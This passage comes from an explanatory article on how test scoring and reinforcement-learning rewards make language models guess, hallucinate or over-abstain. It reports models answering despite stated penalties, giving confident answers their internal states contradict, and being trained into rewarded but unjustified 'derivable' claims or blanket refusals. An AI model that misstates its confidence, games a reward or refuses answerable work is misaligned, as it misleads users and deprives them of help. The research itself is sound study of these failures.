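Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that combines an old idea with a newer one. The old idea is to subtract L points for each error, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L). A tester who starts from a threshold can calculate the matching penalty as L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The preprint misprints this value as 2, but its own formula and the *Nature* article give 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point would be 67%, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would gain 0.1 points on average by ignoring an instruction to answer only above 75%.

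Testers can produce the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstention. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is −L. At a threshold of 75%, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The two systems therefore always rank models in the same order. The researchers used partial credit in their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

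The newer idea is to tell the model how its answer will be scored when asking the question. A question that states its scoring is called an open rubric, and one that doesn't is called a closed rubric. Human exams have long stated their scoring. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams have deducted marks for wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, and the instructions tell candidates about the penalty. An open rubric can also state that there is no penalty for wrong answers, in which case guessing is the requested behaviour and the test measures ordinary accuracy.

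A hidden penalty is a practical problem because the right penalty depends on what the answer is for. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and for the lift an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a developer has to choose one level of caution for every use, and a model tuned for one penalty will score lower than another model when the penalty changes. With a stated penalty, a single model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Developers then don't need to agree on one correct penalty, and testers can pick thresholds at random.

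But stating the penalty makes the test less like ordinary use. People seldom give a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and a model that handles stated penalties well might still misjudge how much an error would matter to a user who states none. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of closed rubrics, which don't state the penalty. They also acknowledge that three categories (right, wrong and abstained) don't account for answers such as "I would guess" or for errors of different severity.

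### A test on four frontier models

The preprint contained only the proposal. For the *Nature* article, the researchers tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran the queries in February 2026 with default settings, so the results are not a fair ranking of the four. A copy of the experiment's instructions, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but gives the same total cost of $2,778.56, so it is unclear which of the two they used.

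The model answered each question twice, independently. If it judged the two answers consistent, the procedure returned the first one. Otherwise it returned "I don't know". This method relies on a finding from earlier SimpleQA tests that answers a model repeats are more likely to be correct.

The researchers asked the questions in their plain form, then again with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell in the table gives the model's score per 100 questions, first without the consistency check and then with it.

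| Model | Plain question, scored at L = 0 | Plain question, scored at L = 1 | Stated L = 0 | Stated L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject the method. The number of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from 28 to 9 per 100 for Gemini and from 44 to 14 for GPT-5. GPT-5 lost about 7 right answers and avoided about 30 wrong ones. Gemini had the least favourable trade-off, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones, but the check still improves its score at any penalty above about 0.5 per wrong answer.

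With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every threshold. At L = 0, however, the researchers used a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers. A developer could use that procedure to raise accuracy on a plain benchmark too. The one- or two-point gains at L = 0 show that a second answer helps when a model has to guess, but they are weak evidence about abstention. The L = 1 results are better evidence, because the same check that looked harmful under ordinary accuracy is clearly useful there.

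The plain L = 1 column also shows that the penalty can favour the check even when the models aren't told about it. Stating the penalty gives the model itself a chance to adapt. Telling the models about a penalty of 1 raised Gemini's own score by 3 points, Claude's by 7, GPT-5's by 13 and Grok's by 20. Stating that there was no penalty also helped Claude, whose accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Claude had abstained on about a third of the plain questions, so its ordinary accuracy had understated how much it could answer when asked to guess.

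### Models that know the penalty and still guess

All four unaided models scored below zero at the two higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, although the prompt included the scoring rule. Each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right at L = 3, or fewer than 90% at L = 9. A model that had accurate confidence estimates and followed the rubric would answer only when its chance of being right was above that threshold, so its accuracy on attempted questions would be well above the threshold too. Mistakes in the test are unlikely to explain the shortfall at L = 3, because they affect about 3% of SimpleQA questions and a negative score requires more than a quarter of the attempted answers to be marked wrong.

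Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, though not often enough. GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped abstaining when the prompt told it to guess. These are different models, but the contrast suggests that it is easier to prompt a model to guess than to abstain when it should.

When the penalty for wrong answers is high, a model's score can depend heavily on whether it leaves questions unanswered when it is unsure. For example, a hypothetical model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. If it answers all 100, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong on average. With a penalty of L = 3 points per wrong answer, it scores 66 − 102 = −36. If it answers only the first 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong on average, and scores 54 − 18 = 36. Under binary grading, answering everything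 would score higher, 66 to 54.

To reach the higher score, the model has to identify the 40 doubtful questions and then act on that. A failure at either step could produce the negative scores in the experiment. If a model estimates a 90% chance of being right when the real chance is 60%, it can follow the rubric and still lose points.

There is evidence that models fail at the second step. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes RiskEval, a test that states a penalty and asks models for either a decision alone or a decision with a confidence score. The questions came from HLE, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was high enough to call for widespread abstention. Their decisions mostly matched the best policy at penalties up to 5, but diverged from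 it abruptly at 10 and above.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) adds that, in the same study, applying the threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their results. Their confidence therefore contained useful information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. The paper also summarises a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which frontier models refused multiple-choice questions more often as the stated penalty grew, but still did not always make the choices that would have earned the most points. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment also suggests that models fail to use information they have, because it improved their scores using only their own answers.

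*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states the penalty for an error. That description fits the RiskEval results well but is too strong for SimpleQA, where most models abstained more as the threshold rose. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since a model may be less likely to abstain after working through a long mathematics problem than after failing to recall a name.

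The wording of the payoffs probably matters as well. *I-CALM* (2026) applies stated payoffs to models in use, where a developer may be able to change the prompt but not the model. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, *I-CALM* found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A test-taker who maximised points would respond to both, since either one raises the confidence threshold for answering. The *Nature* experiment described its rubric as a reward for abstaining, which may have helped the rubric affect the models' behaviour, although a small side test with error penalties gave similar results.

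Other changes to the prompt can affect how often a model abstains, even when the penalty for a wrong answer stays the same. In *I-CALM*, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered collapsed when the prompt included an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know". Other researchers found that models abstained more often when true-or-false questions included an "Unknown" option, and that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A higher abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right against the penalty.

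The correct incentive at test time was therefore not enough. Stating the penalty for an error does not change the parameters that produce the model's decision, and current models often fail to calculate on their own whether an answer is worth the risk. Open rubrics can still show developers which models respond well to a penalty, and so influence which ones they release and improve. To change the behaviour itself, a developer can add an outside check, such as comparing two answers, which takes three model calls per question instead of one. The other option is to build the penalty into training, so that wrong guesses are penalised while the model's parameters can still change.

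## What happens when the right-or-wrong score becomes the training reward?

Correctness-reward training uses a right-or-wrong score as the reward, so the incentive to guess directly shapes the model's parameters. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Most of the training questions come from mathematics and programming.

### One group of eight answers

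Suppose GRPO draws eight answers to a hard question, of which one is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this average.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

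As in the earlier group of four, training reinforces only the correct answer and pushes each abstention down as hard as each error. (A one-point penalty for errors would again put the abstentions above the average.)

The six attempts have a combined advantage of +0.25 and the two abstentions have −0.25, so training on this group makes the model more likely to attempt an answer, even though five of the six attempts were wrong. The correct answer is of little use on other questions, but the habit of attempting an answer can carry over to questions the model knows nothing about.

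In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive the expected advantages when a model chooses between a response with a certain reward and a gamble. With binary grading, abstaining is the certain option and has a reward of 0. If k of the n responses in a group are abstentions and each attempt has probability p of being right, an attempt has an expected advantage of kp/n and an abstention has −(n − k)p/n. An abstention can never score above the group's average, so training on a group can't make the model abstain more.

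Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this raises the correct answer's advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6. In a group with four correct answers out of eight, each correct answer's advantage is only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a lucky guess more strongly than a correct answer to a question the model gets right half the time.

If none of the eight answers is correct, every reward is zero, which equals the group average, so the group has no effect on training. The model therefore learns to guess from questions it occasionally gets right. If six of the eight answers are attempts with a 2% chance of success each, and the other two are abstentions, about 11% of groups include a correct answer. Training on those groups discourages abstention, and the other 89% don't offset this because they have no effect.

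### o3 and o4-mini on questions about people

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report from April 2025, compares these two reasoning models with the earlier o1. OpenAI trained all three with large-scale reinforcement learning on their chains of reasoning. One of the tests, PersonQA, consists of questions on publicly available facts about people.

| Percentage | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
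|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44 | 51 | 79 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but hallucinated about twice as often. On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 100%, which suggests that both are percentages of all questions. If that also holds for PersonQA, o1 left 37 of every 100 questions unanswered and o3 left only 8. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so o1 scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 of the credit that a right answer earns.

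OpenAI likewise explains the difference by saying that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It attributes o4-mini's results to the model's size, since smaller models have less world knowledge. A binary reward would produce this pattern, but the comparison cannot confirm that it did. OpenAI does not report in the system card how the training rewards treated abstentions, and it called for more research into the results.

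### The hallucination tax

Comparing the same model before and after training is a better test. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO with a binary reward to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, then tested them on unanswerable questions.

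Refusals fell substantially in all four models, a loss that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training, which was already low, and 8% afterwards.

In one test problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the model has to work out which one from the average of the rest. The researchers removed the original problem's statement that the numbers start at 1. After ordinary training, a model made up the assumption that there were 18 numbers, then used sound algebra to reach an answer of 37.

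The researchers also trained copies with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. On those problems, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table shows percentages after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
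| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |

The reward was still right-or-wrong and the algorithm still PPO, but the training set now contained questions to which "I don't know" was the right answer. This was enough to restore refusals in three of the four models. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on a harder set of competition problems. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

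This remedy teaches a model to recognise questions that have no answer, which is different from recognising answerable questions that it will get wrong. "I don't know" still earned nothing when the model could not solve a solvable problem. The factual questions were ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refuses 99% of them might still invent a stranger's birthday. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample correct, so some of the rewarded refusals were probably mistakes.

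### Abstention after each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't give the dog's weight. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing, even without the words "I don't know".

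Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants their developers built them from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. However, both models learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on other models' worked answers, so this result is only indirect evidence about the reward's effect.

Their test of Tülu 3 is more direct, because the model's developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention on unanswerable questions. The last stage, PPO with a correctness reward, reduced it. The same happened in the larger 70-billion-parameter version. Although supervised fine-tuning mostly helped, it sharply reduced abstention on questions that lacked necessary context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example answers included few questions of this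 kind.

Reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Bottman and Oblomkov produced a similar gap on purpose. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. The model earned points for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but earned points for "underivable" only with a justification that passed a check. When the reward for the unchecked answer was high enough, training usually led the model to call almost everything derivable. Before this training, they had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all ten models where this happened, the probe still scored the derivable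 case higher in 92–99% of random pairs of one derivable and one underivable case, so the models' internal activity still separated the two even though their answers no longer did.

### Li and Ng's analysis of the binary reward

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that binary rewards cause hallucination even when abstention is not considered. When a model is rarely right, most of its answers produce no update and an occasional success produces a large one. They calculate that the variance of the updates is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right. This variance approaches zero as p does, although they call it extremely high when p is small. However, the ratio of the variance to the square of the average update, (1 − p)/p, does grow as p shrinks. It is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time, so learning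 from rare successes is indeed erratic.

They add that a model must keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, and that this variety raises the risk of falsehoods. This is plausible, but they assume a minimum amount of exploration instead of deriving it from the reward.

In their last result, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question earns 0 every time and gets no update, so training leaves the error in place. This explains why correctness rewards may fail to remove a confident falsehood, but not why they would create one. A model that always abstained would also earn 0 every time and get no update.

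As a remedy, Li and Ng propose rewarding the reasoning as well as the final answer. An automatic verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and gives it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average of these scores to the usual 1 or 0 for the final answer. Training also makes a contradicted sentence less probable even when the response scores above the group's average, and a supported sentence more probable even when the response scores below it.

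The method was used to train small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 58%, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65% to 90%. The method also beat ordinary GRPO on the same training data, so the data alone do not explain the gains. But the method can still favour guessing, because a wrong answer with three supported sentences and one contradicted sentence earns 0.5, while a bare "I don't know" would probably earn 0.

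### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning models do not always do worse on factual tests. The table compares two of them with ordinary models from the same developers. The DeepSeek results on SimpleQA and TriviaQA come from *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's SimpleQA figures come from the original 2024 test of GPT-4o and the 2025 system card, and Li and Ng report the rest. Higher is better in every row.

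| Test and task | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | GPT-4o → o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: recall obscure facts | 23.8 → 28.5 | 38.2 → 47 |
| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions | 76.8 → 79.0 | not reported |
| TruthfulQA: avoid popular falsehoods | 53.0 → 45.2 | 59.0 → 62.4 |
| HaluEval: choose the true answer of two | 70.6 → 51.8 | 62.6 → 70.2 |
| HalluQA: answer misleading questions in Chinese | 59.1 → 51.1 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

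R1 recalled more facts than V3 but was worse at avoiding or rejecting falsehoods, while o1 did better than GPT-4o in every test that compared them. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 44% for o1, then rose to 51% for o3. OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone does not determine whether errors rise or fall.

Li and Ng found much larger declines in small models trained on R1's worked answers, but some of those scores are hard to interpret. One model chose the true answer on HaluEval only 12% of the time, though random guessing would score about 50%. It probably often misread the task or failed to give a usable choice.

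Yao and colleagues suggest that the order of training matters. Four models became more accurate on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. Three models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly became less accurate, and the worst fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. These three models often repeated the same flawed idea in different words or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning. Five models trained only on other models' worked answers also lost accuracy on average.

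However, Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, and a model can become more accurate while also hallucinating more, as o3 did on PersonQA. Their results are therefore good evidence that some reasoning models recall more, but weaker evidence that they hallucinate less. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the effect of complete training pipelines as debated.

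Comparing one model at different reasoning lengths avoids some of these problems, because its parameters stay the same. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models reasoned without web access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. On SimpleQA, more reasoning raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined when it reasoned less. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and its answer was wrong.

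Longer reasoning had the opposite effect on Grok-3 mini, reducing its errors on SimpleQA by 4.4 points. Of the earlier errors it avoided, 93% became abstentions rather than correct answers. Longer reasoning can therefore raise or lower how often a model answers without adding to its knowledge. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none, which agrees with the HalluHard results.

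Reasoning helps more when the model can work out the answer. On FRAMES, whose questions require several facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points from low to medium reasoning effort but did not rise further at high effort. This pattern also fits o3's comparatively low hallucination rate on HalluWorld, where the model does not have to remember the facts.

The later reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained much more often on SimpleQA than o4-mini did, so a reasoning model doesn't have to answer nearly every question. We can't tell from this comparison which rewards OpenAI changed, if any.

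Newer models still have trouble with impossible requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. The models wrote code with no basis in the request or in real software 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. The rate of such code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for the much older CodeLlama 7B. Reasoning before answering was not enough to make models refuse. The models also gave 1,547 responses to solvable requests, and only one was a wrongful refusal.

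## What happens when a model is rewarded for saying "I don't know"?

Training with a right-or-wrong reward cannot make a model abstain more often, but the same algorithm can if abstentions get a higher reward than wrong answers. In experiments since 2024, this has cut errors sharply, though in some the model stopped answering entirely.

### Knowledge feedback

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) introduced an early version of this approach, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), which replaces the human raters in RLHF with an automatic process. The method sorts a model's answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain, then builds preference pairs from them. The pairs include refusals, so the reward model can learn that declining to answer is better than being wrong. PPO then trains the language model against the reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

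The comparisons no longer depend on a rater noticing each falsehood. But the penalty for a wrong answer still depends on the gaps between scores the reward model happens to learn, so the developer does not choose it. Later researchers mostly dropped the reward model and wrote the penalty directly into the reward.

### The three-way reward

A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. With L = 1, the rewards for the earlier group of eight answers now add up to −4, an average of −0.5.

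| Answer | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The six attempts now have a combined advantage of −1.0 and the two abstentions have +1.0, so training on this group makes the model more likely to abstain, although the correct answer still gains the most.

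The same reward discourages abstention on questions the model usually gets right. With five correct answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average reward is +0.5, and each abstention falls 0.5 below it. Abstentions score above the average only when the number of wrong answers, multiplied by L, exceeds the number of right ones. Over many groups, abstaining breaks even when the model's accuracy on the questions it answers equals the usual threshold of L/(1 + L), or 50% here.

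*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with this reward, using GRPO and L = 1, and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows Llama's average results per 100 questions, with abstentions calculated from the other two figures.

| Training | No documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
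|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32 | 53 | 15 | 38 | 54 | 8 |
| RLHF | 21 | 58 | 22 | 43 | 50 | 8 |
| RLKF | 25 | 35 | 40 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37 | 63 | 0 | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 31 | 21 | 49 | 44 | 19 | 37 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers and never abstained. Without documents in the prompt, TruthRL gave about 6 fewer right answers than that model and 43 fewer wrong ones. RLKF also reduced errors but lost more right answers than TruthRL did. The RLHF version did better than the untrained model only when the prompt included documents, and did worse otherwise.

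After TruthRL training, Llama answering without documents got 8% right and 16% wrong on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. It would have scored higher by declining every question, but its score was still far higher than before training, when it got 65% wrong.

### Choosing the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* tests what happens as L grows. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty. On difficult competition mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave these results per 100 problems:

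| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

A penalty of 1 for wrong answers removed almost half of the errors and lost one right answer. Raising the penalty to 10 added about 28 abstentions, roughly 25 of them on problems that the model trained with a penalty of 1 got right. These abstentions were roughly what the reward favored, even though they look needless. With a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 91%, and on these problems it was about 88%. A user would prefer this model to the one trained with a penalty of 1 only if a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer did good.

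The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15% wrong. At L = 1, the error rate fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, so it had learned some ability to tell easier puzzles from harder ones. At L = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At L = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and did not recover.

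An abstention can also be a signal to try again. When the researchers passed each puzzle from the most cautious model to progressively less cautious ones until one answered, accuracy reached 88.1% with an average of 2.2 queries. Asking the L = 1 model again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

### Collapse into constant abstention

If all eight of the model's responses to a question are abstentions, they receive equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them. If this happens on nearly every question, training stops making progress.

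Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and examined the groups in which training could make abstention more or less likely. Early in training, most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Every such group makes abstention more likely, so the model learned to abstain before it had explored what it could answer. With a batch size of 64, it soon abstained on every question. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy.

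Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, identify three conditions that are jointly needed for collapse in their mathematical model:

1. Answering every question loses points on average.
2. The decisions to answer different questions depend on shared parameters, so that discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
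3. Abstention is an action that the model chooses during training.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model might seem to prevent this. To see why it fails, let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, v the log-odds of that probability, v₀ its starting value, and s the average score from answering. For one question, the pressure on v is

a(1 − a) · [ s − β(v − v₀) ]

The second term in the brackets pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour, but the factor outside the brackets multiplies both terms. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the effects of the reward and the pull both become about 250 times weaker. A model that has nearly stopped answering is therefore under little pressure to start again. As it answers less, its average reward rises from a negative number towards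 zero, which can look like progress to a developer who watches only that curve.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of them right, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in a control run, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then partly recovered.

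The researchers designed these runs to meet the conditions. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything lost points, and they made the model's first word a choice between answering and refusing. The first condition may be common in practice, though. Nearly all the models first tested on AA-Omniscience had negative net scores, so answering everything would lose them points if they were trained at L = 1 on questions that hard.

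A small study by another group fits the first condition closely. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option.

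| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it attempted. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose above that figure. Qwen was right on about 71%, which is above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate showed no such jump. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump was far larger.

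The first condition alone is not enough. Llama's score on the TruthRL tests was negative before it was trained without documents, yet it still answered half the questions afterwards. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may not have met the condition. They also note that a collapse may be under way even while rewards are rising.

Two fixes follow from these conditions. A developer can choose the mix of questions and the penalty so that the model's average score starts above zero. Or, as Che and colleagues recommend, the developer can have the model answer every question during training, reward it for stating its confidence accurately, and apply the threshold afterwards.

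A model can also fail to learn abstention because it rarely or never abstains during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" to 0.03% of questions before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers at random. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers fell from 46% to 35%. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when they first trained a model with a right-or-wrong reward. The model stopped abstaining altogether, and rewarding abstention in the second stage did not reverse this.

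### When GRPO erases the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two different rewards. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, for example, the rewards are −1 and 0 at L = 1, and −9 and 0 at L = 9. After the division, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1 in both cases.

This can give even a tiny reward for abstaining a large effect. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent, a model that can query Wikipedia several times before it answers. They gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. An agent that maximised this reward would answer whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B refused 99.9% of the questions. Without the abstention reward, it had learned to answer 49% of them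 correctly. Early in training the agent was probably bad at searching, so many of its groups would have contained only errors and refusals. In those groups, the division made a gap of 0.05 count as much as a gap of 1.

Teaching the agent to search before rewarding refusals prevented this collapse. After fine-tuning on 5,000 worked searches from a stronger model, the agent refused 24% of the time with an abstention reward of 0.2. Shi and colleagues' remedy of adding unanswerable questions gave less predictable results here. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent refused 52% of test questions without fine-tuning on the worked searches, but only 2% with it.

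The division also undermines high penalties. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one attempt. The attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever L is. Answering therefore has a positive expected advantage whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer set L = 9 to get a threshold of 90%. As Che and colleagues point out, a model that abstains most of the time can therefore learn to answer questions that the penalty was meant to make it decline.

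### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model can almost answer a question or has no chance of getting it right. Several newer methods estimate the model's chance of answering correctly and adjust the reward based on that estimate.

KARL uses the group of sampled answers to decide whether a question counts as known. If at least one answer is correct, the question is known, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1. To avoid the abstention trap, KARL trains the model in two stages. In the first, half of the data use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all the data.

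The table compares copies of Llama 3.1 8B that Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions. The biomedical questions come from BioASQ, which was not part of the training. Figures are per 100 questions.

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | Biomedical: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
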